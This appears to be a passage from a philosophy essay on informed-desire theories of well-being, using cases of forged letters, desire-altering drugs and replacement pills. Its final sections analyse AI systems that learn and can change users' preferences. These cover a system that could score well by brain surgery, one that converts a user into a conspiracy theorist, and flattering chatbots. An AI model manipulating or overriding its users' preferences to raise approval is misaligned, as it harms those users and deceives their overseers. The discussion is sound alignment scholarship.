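The forged letters make Ada believe that her brother is safe, and she forms new desires because of that belief. Suppose she stops searching for him and spends her savings on a piano, which she wants with a strength of 4. This desire is real and it is satisfied, so the standard desire theory has to count it in favour of the letters. But if she had known that her brother was in danger, she wouldn't have wanted a piano while the money could have helped to find him, so $s^*$ for the piano is 0. The same applies to her wish to go on feeling as she does, because she welcomes the feeling only as long as she thinks her brother wrote to her.

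This works only because the formula still contains $t$. If a desire theorist idealised Ada's desires but counted them as satisfied whenever she believed they were, the letters would still be worth 10. Ada would still want her brother to be safe however much she knew, and the letters make her believe that he is.

The drug that makes Ada care about the bridge instead is much harder to deal with, because it doesn't deceive her about anything. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* notes that the pill that replaces Arneson's attachments likewise leaves him with accurate beliefs about his connection to the world. We can tell Ada where her brother is, how frightened he is and exactly what the drug did to her, and she may listen with interest but still care about the bridge instead.

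Sidgwick's forecast might revive Ada's concern, since most people who vividly imagined a brother's fear would be moved by it. Whether it moved her would depend on how thorough the drug was. Brandt's therapy has the same limitation. If someone had made her fond of the bridge by giving her chocolate whenever she looked at it, the fondness might fade as she kept reminding herself that the bridge and the chocolate are unconnected. If a surgeon had rewired her brain so that the desire could never fade, Brandt would have to count it as rational. It seems odd that a manipulated desire should count towards someone's well-being only if the manipulation was thorough.

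Harsanyi could say that a drugged person is in no state to make rational choices, but Ada is calm and reasons well. Calling her state of mind defective just because she no longer cares about her brother would assume that she ought to care about him. On Railton's view, the answer depends on whether we inform Ada as she was before the drug or as she is afterwards. An adviser based on the earlier Ada will want her to refuse the drug, while one based on the later Ada will care about the bridge. We would need a separate rule about when someone has to hold a desire for it to count.

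Yudkowsky's procedure has more ways to protect Ada. If the drugged Ada still wishes she were a loving sister, extrapolating that wish would restore her concern, much as extrapolation removed Fred's hatred. The preference adjustment machine could delete this wish too, but the extrapolated wishes of the billions of people it hadn't changed might agree on preventing such treatment. That protection disappears if everyone has already been through the machine. The procedure starts from people as they are when it is switched on, so someone could manipulate the result by changing their desires beforehand.

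Information does not always turn people against the experience machine. Many of De Brigard's students wanted to stay on it after learning what it was. Some people may refuse to plug in only because they expect the machine to break, and they might change their minds if they learned that it never would.

The result also depends on what we count as information. Sobel thinks the point of informing people is to show them what an option would be like, including how it would feel. A life on the machine feels like an ordinary life that happens to go well, since the person living it doesn't know about the tank. Even a perfect forecast of how it would feel would give her nothing to object to. Most people object to a fact that isn't part of the experience. Sobel requires an accurate understanding of such facts too, but someone who had just felt fifty happy years from the inside might not care much when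 she was told the cause.

### Too many lives for one judge

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. He objects most to the idea that a single person could know what every possible life would be like for her. *Against utilitarianism*, an online essay about his paper, breaks the argument into cases.

If Ada's idealised self only reads about the lives, she may not know what they are like, just as someone who has only read about grief doesn't know what it is to grieve. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, the early lives will change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is first kisses. Once Ada has had several, she can no longer find out what another would have been like for someone who had never kissed anybody. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience each first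 kiss as her first, but she has to reach a verdict during each life, and the verdicts may conflict.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises the related problem that we would have to compare our possible lives as the different people we would become by living them. If Ada became a nun, she might think that life as a racing driver would have been a waste, and as a racing driver she might think the same about the convent. She couldn't work out which opinion to adopt just by knowing both.

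One reply is that the judge doesn't have to be perfect. *Against utilitarianism* points out that Sobel's argument assumes she must never make a mistake, and that a similar demand would defeat nearly any moral theory. The essay describes two theses that defend a lower standard for the judge. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time, with a points system to settle ties and inconsistencies, and accepts that the ranking will be accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa thinks an idealised person could assess a life using ordinary factual knowledge, without taking the viewpoint of someone living it. A reader of the essay adds that some pairs of lives may have no ranking, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

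These replies seem good enough for Ada. To reject the letters, she only needs to know that her brother didn't write them, not what it is like to be a nun. Murphy (1999), who defends a simpler desire theory, similarly suggests that a theory requiring less than full information might escape the objection. The replies are less help to a utilitarian who has to add up whole lives, because lives without a ranking can't have precise totals.

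Utilitarians also have to compare one person's life with another's, which requires an even more versatile judge. Greaves and Lederman explain how Harsanyi hoped to do this. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. But each could also have a preference between eating meat as Makena, with Makena's tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Harsanyi thought that everyone ultimately has the same preferences about such alternatives, so we could use them to put everyone's well-being on one scale. Greaves and Lederman think this is false on the usual, fairly minimal understanding of what it is to be informed and rational. That seems right, because someone who cares mainly about achievement and someone who cares mainly about company could know everything about two lives and still disagree about which they would rather have.

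In 2009 Sobel still thought that idealised desires provided the most plausible account of well-being available, although he admitted that his earlier objections to them were serious.

### An adviser who isn't much like you

People are often attracted to the desire theory because it connects what is good for someone with what she cares about. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it might have nothing to do with what motivates her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the same intuition, that we mustn't judge someone's life by goals completely alien to her own.

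Idealising puts this connection at risk. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, points out that a person's perfectly rational self may have quite different interests from hers, so satisfying its preferences might leave her indifferent or even deeply upset. Murphy quotes a reason from the 1994 paper, where Sobel argues that we can value things as we do largely because of the limitations that idealising removes. Ada treasures an afternoon with her brother partly because she won't have many more of them and doesn't know how many. An idealised Ada who had already lived through every afternoon they could spend together might not treasure any of them.

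Railton can reply that A+ doesn't have to share A's tastes. A+ is supposed to say what he would want if he were in A's position, so he can recommend afternoons to A even if they bore him. His advice is also based on facts about A, because, as Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms* explains, what A+ would want depends on A's current dispositions. Sobel adds that a good we don't yet want needn't feel alien. If Sobel would enjoy butter pecan ice cream, it suits him even if he has never thought of trying it. Visitors to a town similarly ask locals where to eat because they might enjoy places they don't know about.

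This is convincing for ice cream, because the visitor will recognise that the advice was good once she has eaten. It is less convincing if she would have to become a different person to agree. Yudkowsky measures this difficulty as "distance". At a short distance, you would readily agree if someone explained your volition to you. At a medium distance, you would agree only after a long education. At a long distance, you couldn't understand the explanation at all. He imagines that our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that mean nothing to us. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He argues that the further an extrapolation goes, the less we should trust its specific recommendations, though we should still listen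 to its warnings.

Without that rule, a utilitarian who counts idealised desires could force people who refuse the experience machine to connect to it, on the grounds that they would want it if they knew more. Liberty Fund's *A Critique of Preferentism* warns that anyone who corrects people's preferences may substitute her own judgement for theirs. Yudkowsky agreed where human beings are concerned. He said that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. He made an exception for the artificial intelligence because he thought that granting someone a disastrous wish wouldn't help them, even if they had ignored a warning.

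Railton's adviser might not want to help. *Against utilitarianism* mentions Sobel's suggestion that the idealised self might despise us for being so pathetic and wish us dead, but dismisses it as treating an abstract ideal too much like a human being. Railton's theory does define A's good by what somebody wants for him, though, so it matters whether that person wishes him well. Stipulating that A+ wants whatever is best for A would make the theory circular, because we would need to know what is best for A before we could describe A+, and the theory was supposed to tell us what is best for A.

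Another difficulty is that the adviser knows things that the person being advised doesn't. Suppose Ada's brother needs rescuing from a particular farmhouse, and nothing she has learned points to it. Her adviser, who is her informed self, knows she should go there. But Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, holds that my informed self can't want me to want something that it would be irrational for me to want, and it would be irrational for Ada to search one farmhouse out of thousands for no reason. The adviser could recommend it only if there were a reliable way to pass on the information. On this view, what the adviser can reasonably want for Ada depends on what it could tell her, although the rescue would do her just as much good either way.

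### Choosing the order of the facts

In Sobel's ice cream example, testers who want to know which flavour someone likes best vary the order in which she tastes them, because the toothpaste she used that morning might spoil whichever comes first. Similar precautions may be needed when someone learns the facts about a life. Suppose Ada's brother once stole from her and later nursed her through a long illness. If she hears about the illness first, she may forgive the theft as out of character. If she hears about the theft first, she may think he nursed her to get at her money. She ends up knowing the same two facts either way, but what she wants for him may depend on which she heard first.

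Defenders of full information can answer that someone who knew everything would also know why her brother nursed her and that the order had influenced her. That would correct her beliefs but might not correct her feelings, since we can know that a bad first impression was unfair and still dislike the person. Brandt's therapy makes this problem worse because it relies on repetition. A patient who needs an operation to save her leg might stop wanting it if she vividly pictured the surgery twenty times before she pictured herself walking.

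This would give whoever runs the procedure a great deal of power. Ten facts can come in 3,628,800 different orders. If only 1% of these would lead a woman to want the experience machine, that is more than 36,000 orders, and someone who wanted to plug her in would need only one. He wouldn't have to lie to her, drug her or even speak to her, because the theory is about what she *would* want after learning the facts in that order. A utilitarian could raise her measured well-being by choosing the procedure that makes her idealised desires easiest to satisfy.

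A related problem is when to stop adding information. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Loeb worries that our judgements about what is good will keep changing as we learn more. If we stop at what scientists know today, what is good for someone will depend on the state of science in her lifetime, which Loeb finds implausible.

Yudkowsky thinks that different reasonable starting definitions of a person's volition might settle on different final ones, and that the programmers can't avoid influencing the result. He would allow them about three attempts and forbid them to keep trying definitions until they found an outcome they liked, which he calls gerrymandering. Choosing between three outcomes would give the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence, where one bit is a choice between two options, and choosing between sixteen would give them four. They might also appoint a Last Judge, who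 could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not change it. This keeps the judge's influence small only if he can't ask for another outcome whenever he rejects one.

The best solution may be to count only the desires a person would have whatever order they learned the facts in. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that where extrapolations diverge, we should leave people's options open and wait for them to decide. Ada would presumably reject the forged letters whatever order she learned the facts in, so this solution handles her case. But students' answers about the experience machine changed with small differences in how researchers described the choice. If their informed desires are equally sensitive, then for many of them, a theory that counts only stable desires won't determine whether plugging in would be good.

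### Why correct a desire at all

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks what entitles a desire theorist to correct people's desires. We put new batteries in a watch because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would have no reason to replace them. According to the desire theory, things are good for us because we want them. Enoch concludes that its defenders likewise have no reason to correct our desires, unless they secretly think that some things are good for us whether or not we want them, and want our desires to match.

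Sobel denies that idealisers are working backwards from answers they already believe. Anyone doing that, he says, would hardly choose a test as hard to consult as the preferences of a fully informed person. His own explanation is that information helps ensure that a desire is really for its object. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it, which isn't the one on offer. Giving her the facts lets her respond to the real option in her own way, without imposing an outside standard on her. The careful ice cream test does the same for people choosing a flavour, without assuming that any flavour is best.

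This seems a good defence of giving people facts, but it doesn't cover everything idealisers have added. A well-informed sadist may want his victim's pain exactly as it is, so Sobel's explanation gives Harsanyi no reason to leave that desire out. Harsanyi excluded it for moral reasons, which don't come from the sadist's own preferences. Other philosophers doubt that idealising is needed even for facts. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) cites Lin as arguing that an account of welfare can do without it.

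Yudkowsky tries to take every standard from the people whose wishes he is extrapolating. He considers a programmer who extrapolates compassion but not hatred, and asks how the programmer decided that compassion was better. The programmer made that judgement with a human mind, so Yudkowsky would extrapolate people's ability to make such judgements instead of building in one person's verdict. He also recognises that the extrapolation has to start somewhere. We can ask what people would mean by "wise" if they knew more and thought faster, but not what they would mean by it if they were wiser, because we would first need to know what wisdom is.

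Greaves and Lederman draw the line in a similar place. A theory can require people to be consistent and to know the facts, but it can't require them to see that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless. If it did, it would be relying on some other account of what is good for people. This makes it hard to exclude Ada's desire about the bridge. A theorist could say that brothers are more worth caring about than bridges, but Greaves and Lederman rule out that kind of judgement. Or she could say that a desire doesn't count if somebody implanted it with a drug. That makes no claim about what is worth wanting, but it isn't a requirement to be informed either, since Ada can know where her desire came from and still have it.

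## Which desires count when an act changes them

We can judge the drug that makes Ada care about a bridge instead of her brother by the desire she had before taking it or by the one she has afterwards. Giving her more information doesn't settle which desire to use. A utilitarian who wants to rule out the drug could instead say that when an act changes what someone wants, we should count only the desires the person had at certain times, or only the changes the person approved of.

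Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) raised the general problem. Whether someone has led a prudent life seems to depend on her own idea of what is good, but people's values change throughout their lives, and their values at one time may conflict radically with their values at another.

A rule that deals with Ada's drug also has to give sensible results in ordinary life. A boy of ten may prefer fishing to school, until years of lessons turn him into someone who loves novels and rarely thinks about fishing. His teachers changed his desires without asking him, and most people would say they did him good. Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who wants a roller-coaster ride on his fiftieth birthday tests the rule differently. Suppose his parents could make a binding arrangement now that will put him on the ride at fifty, when he would much rather stay at home. Nobody has tampered with his desires,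 but he no longer has the one he had at six.

### Before, after or always

The table shows whether each rule favours the drug, the schooling and the arrangement for the ride.

| What counts | Ada's drug | School | The ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desires held before the act | No | No | Yes |
| Desires held when the outcome occurs | Yes | Yes | No |
| All desires ever held | Yes, if the new ones are strong enough | Yes, if the new ones are strong enough | Yes, if he wanted it more than he later minds it |
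| New desires only if the person approved of the change beforehand | No, unless she agreed | No, unless he agreed | Yes, unless at six he was happy to lose interest |
| New desires only if the person approves of the change afterwards | Yes | Yes | No, if he is glad he outgrew it |

Most people would probably want the answers to be no, yes and no. None of the rules gives those answers without special assumptions, and all of them treat the drug and the school alike.

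Counting the desires people have before an act protects Ada only if no one has already changed her desires. Once she has taken the drug, her desires before any later act are about the bridge. The rule then gives no reason to offer her an antidote, and it gives a reason to withhold one if she would rather stay as she is.

Counting all the desires Ada ever has avoids this problem, because her love for her brother still counts after she has lost it. If frustrated desires count as negative, her total is −10 when nobody helps her, 0 with the drug, which adds a satisfied desire of strength 10, and 10 with the rescue. The rescue is therefore better than the drug for one person. But a helper with 100 to spend can still raise the total by 1,000 with a hundred doses, and by only 20 with one rescue.

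One could give some times more weight than others. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes trying to decide whether to adopt a child, when his current values might push him to remain child-free and his future values as a parent might endorse adopting. He proposes that someone in this position should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. The collective's verdict is a weighted average of its members' verdicts. If $u_k$ is how good an outcome is by the values of the self in year $k$, and $w_k$ is that self's weight, with the weights adding up to 1, the outcome is worth

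$$\sum_k w_k \cdot u_k$$

Suppose Ada is thirty, has cared about her brother for twenty-five years and will live for another fifty. If every year has the same weight and all the selves feel equally strongly, fifty years of selves approve of the drug and twenty-five object. Giving each past year three times the weight of a future year reverses this, by 75 to 50. The same weights still favour sending the boy to school, by 70 to 15, because he has liked fishing for only five years and has seventy ahead of him. But these results depend entirely on their ages. The same weights would justify giving Ada's drug to a ten-year-old girl who had loved her brother for five years.

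There is a better reason to leave the fifty-year-old at home. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) notes that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Many people, for example, want to be married only if they will still want it once they are. Ideals usually lack this condition. Bykvist says his present desire to be honest in the future applies even if he becomes dishonest and no longer cares about honesty.

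The child presumably wants the ride because he imagines enjoying it, and if he understood that he would dread it at fifty, he would probably lose interest in the arrangement. Ada, however, wants her brother to be safe whether or not she goes on caring about him. So a utilitarian could still count a lost desire, but only if it wasn't conditional on the person continuing to have it. The boy's liking for fishing would then mostly not count. But if a devout boy wanted to keep his faith even if school made him stop wanting to, he would lose something that counted. That seems right, even if he should go to school anyway.

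But this gives us a reason only to keep counting Ada's old desire. It doesn't stop the new one from outweighing it.

### Two possible lives

Bykvist also explains why it is hard to judge a choice by whether the person will prefer it afterwards. A philosopher can take a job in Oxford or become a professional fiddler in Sweden, and he will come to prefer whichever he chooses, so both options would count as right by this test. A bachelor knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single, so neither of his options would count as right.

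It is tempting to say that if someone would prefer one life to another whichever she led, the first must be better for her. Bykvist shows that this can conflict with the equally tempting idea that a life is good for someone if she favours it while living it. In his example, positive numbers stand for favouring a life, negative numbers for disfavouring it, and zero for indifference:

| | Her attitude to the first life | Her attitude to the second life |
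|---|---|---|
| If she leads the first life | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads the second life | 8 | 6 |

She would rate the first life 0 and the second −2 if she led the first, and 8 and 6 if she led the second, so she prefers the first either way. But she would be indifferent to the first life while living it, and she would like the second. If a life is good for her only when she favours it while living it, the second is good for her and the first isn't, so the first can't be better for her.

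Bykvist gives up the first idea. To compare two lives, he uses her attitude to each life while she is living it, so here he compares 0 with 6 and concludes that the second life is better for her. He calls this thinking diagonally, because the numbers he compares lie on the diagonal of the table. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, had already concluded that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you ought to do for your own sake. McKerlie (2007) agrees with the general idea, and holds that if a choice will produce one of two future selves with conflicting preferences, prudence requires creating the one with more well-being.

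This seems to favour the drug. If nobody can rescue her brother, Ada's attitude to her life is −10 without the drug and 10 with it. Her horror at the thought of the drugged life is off the diagonal, so it doesn't count.

Bykvist would not have to accept this. His model assumes that a person has the same attitudes throughout each of her possible lives, and he says it doesn't deal with conflicts over time or with creating new desires and satisfying them. It applies more directly to a girl drugged at birth so that she never cares about her brother and always loves bridges. Her brother has lost a loving sister, but it is much less obvious that the girl is worse off than she would have been without the drug. So part of what seems bad for Ada may be losing an attachment she already had.

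Bykvist also restricts his model to attitudes that are rational and autonomous. A utilitarian could exclude the bridge for that reason, but would then need an account of autonomy to explain why the desire is not autonomous.

### No credit for new attachments

The same problem arises for someone who is already happy, as with the pill that would replace Richard Arneson's husband, friends and hobbies with an intense desire to read about science. Arneson isn't in distress, so pain relief can't justify the pill.

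*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* sets two conditions for explaining why the pill would be bad for him. His original desires must count as less satisfied or more frustrated, and the satisfaction of the new ones must not entirely make up for this. A rule about remembering lost desires can't meet the second condition. Views that give no credit for creating satisfied desires can meet both. One version of these views counts only the desires that exist now, and another counts only those that would exist whatever we did.

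On the second version, Arneson's love of his husband counts, because he has had it whether or not he takes the pill. His future passion for science doesn't count, because it will exist only if he takes it. Ada's drug fails for the same reason. So does the obvious defence of school, that the boy will come to enjoy novels, because he will love them only if his teachers make him read. A different defence is that he will want friends, money and something to do in his free time in any case, and school helps with all of these. He may also already be disposed to enjoy stories without knowing it, in which case the teachers are partly discovering a taste he has. This defence seems adequate for most schooling, but it works less well for a music teacher whose only achievement is to have given a love of music to a pupil who would have been content without it.

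The essay also discusses a compromise that gives new desires some credit, so that replacing someone's attachments benefits him only if the gain is large enough. If the gain has to exceed 50, a pill that produces a gain of 40 is bad for Arneson, but one that produces 60 is good for him. If there is no limit to how strong the new desires can be, a pill could produce a gain large enough to pass any fixed threshold. The essay rejects the compromise because it still imposes other people's values on Arneson, and suggests that we should just listen to his.

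The essay connects this with the "Platinum Rule" of treating others as they would have us treat them. If we never give Arneson the pill, we treat him as he wishes throughout his life, whereas forcing him to take it goes against his wishes at the time, even if he thanks us later. This asymmetry is real, but it depends on Arneson's present wishes. If he had always wanted to be free of his attachments, following the rule would mean giving him the pill.

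### Whether utility can explain consent

Asking Arneson first seems the simplest safeguard. Pettigrew's work on "nudges" (ways of steering people's choices without forcing them) shows why asking him afterwards isn't enough. One test of a nudge is whether the person judges it legitimate afterwards. Pettigrew discusses a concern that Paul and Sunstein raised about this test in 2019. If the nudge leads to an experience that changes someone's values, she may approve of the nudge only because her values have changed. Ada will approve of the drug for this reason.

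The utilitarian R. M. Hare held a principle that might seem to narrow the gap between approving of a change beforehand and approving of it afterwards. As Rabinowicz (2009) explains it in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, if I fully know what I would prefer in some hypothetical situation, I must now have an equally strong preference about what happens in that situation. So if Ada fully understood how she would feel on the drug, she would now want her drugged self to have her way. Rabinowicz doubts this. He knows that if he were a sadist he would want to cause pain, but knowing this doesn't make him want to cause pain in that case. Ada can similarly want somebody to give her the antidote, however much her drugged self would object. And even if Hare were right, she would be agreeing only to how people should treat her once drugged, not to taking the drug.

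Requiring consent beforehand has problems too. Small children can't give it, so parents have to decide for them. Someone can also produce Ada's consent by first giving her a milder drug that makes her want the stronger one. The consent therefore has to come before any interference, which requires deciding what counts as interference.

A utilitarian can defend most of our concern for consent without treating it as valuable in itself. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* gives two reasons for this concern: people tend to be worse off when others override them, and overriding them undermines trust and cooperation. Suppose a pill produces a gain of 50 when it suits the person and a loss of 300 when it doesn't. Giving it to people without asking is harmful on average if it is unsuitable for more than one person in seven. Few people could be confident of judging a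 stranger that well, and a stranger's refusal is evidence that the pill doesn't suit him. But in Arneson's case, by stipulation, the gain is certain and nobody will find out, so neither reason applies.

Another option is to accept that the pill would be better for Arneson but forbid anyone to force it on him. The essay raises the question of what the ban would be for if forcing him really would be better for him. One answer is that people may have a right to run their own lives even when they run them badly, as someone may have a right to marry a person who will make her miserable. But then autonomy is a separate value, and the right to refuse the pill isn't a way of protecting Arneson's well-being.

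A rule against force also doesn't explain why most people would stop Arneson from swallowing the pill by accident. They might think the pill is bad for him after all, or that his choice deserves protection even when nobody is forcing him.

Adding autonomy to the total doesn't protect any particular person. If respecting someone's refusal is worth 50, we should still force a pill on him when it produces a gain of 60. A utilitarian would also override one refusal to prevent five other people from having theirs overridden. Respect for consent would guarantee that nobody forces Arneson to take the pill only if it limited what we may do to raise the total. Someone who accepts such a limit is no longer a pure maximiser, even if she thinks well-being is the only good.

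It isn't even clear what autonomy requires when people's values change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, says philosophers have discussed at length what such changes mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. If Arneson signs a contract at thirty that requires his doctors to give him the pill at fifty, and then refuses it when the time comes, his younger and older selves could each claim that respecting his autonomy means following their wishes.

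### Letting present people judge the future

Researchers face the same question when they design artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn what people want and can also change it. Some have stated rules for answering it precisely enough that we can work out what an AI system following each rule would do.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a two-stage system. First it only watches people and builds a model of them. Then it acts, using the model to predict how people would rate each possible future from 0 to 1. If it got these ratings by the obvious method, asking the simulated people *in* each future how they like it, it could score well by performing brain surgery on them. Hibbard acknowledges that his 2001 proposal, to reward AI for signs of human happiness, had this flaw.

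His solution is to bring the people of today to the future. The system simulates a future world, lets a simulated version of each present person explore it, and asks that person for a rating. If $u_d^{\text{now}}$ is the rating that person $d$ would give as she is now, and there are $n$ people, a future is worth

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} u_d^{\text{now}}(\text{future})$$

The present Ada might give 0.9 to the future in which her brother is safe and 0.1 to the one in which she is gazing at the bridge. The drugged Ada would be delighted with the second future, but her rating doesn't count. The future with the forged letters should also get a low rating if Ada can look for her brother in the simulation, because she would find him still in danger. Hibbard also fixes the list of people, so the system gains nothing by creating new people who are easy to please.

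The system can't raise its score by altering the people who do the scoring, but it can still do so by altering people in ways that others would like. Suppose ninety people out of a hundred would give 1 to a future in which somebody has made an unpopular minority docile, and the ten members of the minority would give it 0. The average is 0.9, which beats a future that everyone rates at 0.8. Hibbard prefers a version in which raising a low rating adds more to the score than raising a high one. That would help the minority if the extra weight were large enough, but it wouldn't guarantee that nobody altered them.

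Using today's ratings for ever would also be a disaster. Hibbard asks whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and proposes that the system relearn people's values regularly. The system doesn't update in order to raise its expected score, so it still has no reason to alter people in advance. But if something else has changed Ada in the meantime, the next update will record that she cares about the bridge.

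### Informing and overriding

Telling Ada something can change what she does as much as drugging her can. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, suggest a way to distinguish the two. They describe a person using a reward function $R$, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into behaviour, including all her mistakes. An act overrides her preferences if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high *regret*, meaning a result much worse by $R$ than the best one available.

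Suppose Ada can save her brother by going to a certain farmhouse, and saving him is worth 10 under her reward function. If someone tells her where he is, she goes, and the regret is 0. If someone drugs her, she stays at home, and the regret is 10. Both acts change her behaviour, but only the drugging makes her worse at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same distinction between informative and manipulative advertisements.

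The definition works only if we already know that $R$ is about her brother. Their main result is that we can't infer this from behaviour alone. An observer who sees Ada at the window could conclude that she wants her brother to be safe and that something has disabled her, or that she wants to look at the bridge and is succeeding. Both explanations fit everything she does, and preferring the simpler one doesn't help. We have to assume which desires are really hers, which is what we hoped to learn from a theory of overriding.

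Even a small doubt about which desires count can lead a system to override Ada. Suppose it is 99% sure that only her original desire counts and assigns a 1% chance to an implanted desire counting too. If it leaves her alone, she achieves 10. It could instead make her want something very easy to get, worth 100 if the new desire counts, but it would then search slightly less well for her brother, which would lower the 10 to 9.5. The expected value of doing this is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the system overrides her.

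The definition also gives strange results when people make mistakes. If Ada searches badly, a system that left her to search in her own way would count as overriding her, while one that took control of her body and searched perfectly would not, because it would leave no regret. Armstrong and Mindermann recognise this and say their framework doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". They conclude that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person.

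### Eight rules for a system that can change its users

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight rules for systems of this kind. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks for fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may do best by soothing her worries about her health until she is happy with her diet.

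In one model, a person has one of several possible "cognitive states", each with its own way of rating what the system does. The system's actions can affect both the world and her state, so a rule has to specify which state's ratings count.

| Rule | Whose ratings count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | The system changes her early so that she rates everything highly later |
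| Final | The person's at the end | Her earlier objections don't count at all |
| Initial | The person's at the start | She can't change her mind, or she ends up miserable for an old ambition |
| Natural shifts | The ones she would have come to give without the system | It can't help her to improve on these, and may still influence her badly |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but her states must develop as they would have without the system | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
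| Myopic | The person's at the next step only | The system is less useful and may still influence her |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and following it may still move her away from it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Those of every state she could be in, which must all rate the result at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues' case against the real-time rule concerns Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he were a conspiracy theorist. The first one the system shows him scores −100. By the next step he has become a conspiracy theorist, and each theory he sees from then on scores 100, so from the third step onwards the total is higher than if the system had not converted him. They also prove a more general result for a simple class of cases in which a single permanent change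 is possible: a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if the person's long-run average rating would be higher after it than it could be without it. Suppose drugging Ada lowers her total rating by 500 once and then adds 8 a day. From the sixty-third day, her total is higher than it would have been without the drug.

Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives and creates others. Clickbait attracts people today but makes them trust the site less next month, so only a system that ignores next month will favour it.

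The initial rule, which is the closest to Hibbard's, fails with Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. By his initial ratings, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there. But becoming a poet makes him hate being one, so he spends the rest of his life at −10 a step. If Bob had already been a convert when the system started, this rule would also have made the system keep him one.

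The most cautious rule requires every possible version of the person to agree. It forbids Ada's drug, because her present self objects, and allows the rescue as long as none of her other possible selves would rate it below doing nothing. But this gives a veto to selves who may never exist. If the system could make Ada hate her brother, the Ada who hated him would be one of her possible selves, and her objection would block the rescue.

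Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their examples support this in the sense that every rule fails in at least one case, and they describe the examples as proofs that such failures exist. The examples don't show how often each rule would fail with real people, or that no other rule could do better. They say only that a straightforward solution may not exist. They also think acceptable compromises may be possible, since people manage to help each other without any theory of changing selves.

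Some of these problems already occur. Carroll and colleagues cite chatbots that flatter their users and recommender systems that promote clickbait as documented cases of undesirable influence, though they claim only that these cases are consistent with their model. Companies often train chatbots by having people compare finished answers, which resembles the final rule. A system can win these comparisons by being right, but also by sounding authoritative or hiding information. To show that a system had raised approval while leaving people no better off, researchers would also need to measure what users came to believe and how things went for them.

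Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and question whether there is a fixed set of preferences to protect. They describe preferences as layered processes that people construct through experience, including their interactions with AI, rather than as a single target to satisfy. This is plausible for someone's taste in music or views on a new technology, which may hardly exist until something prompts them. In those cases, a rule based on what the person wanted beforehand gives little guidance. The objection is weaker in Ada's case, because she loved her brother long before anyone thought of helping her.

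Carroll and colleagues also show that changing the story behind an example, but none of its numbers, can make the same influence look desirable. This explains why the drug and the school got the same result under every rule in the first table. In both cases the earlier self objects, the change happens anyway, and the later self is pleased, so a rule based only on who wanted what, when and how much can't distinguish them.

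The obvious difference is how the change happens. A good teacher gives the boy books and reasons, which he can find dull or unconvincing, whereas the drug works whatever Ada thinks about bridges. But parents also teach a three-year-old to share by praising her until she wants to, before she can assess any reason for it, and hardly anyone thinks they have wronged her. To distinguish this kind of teaching from the drug, we may have to say that generosity is worth acquiring and that indifference to a brother in danger isn't.
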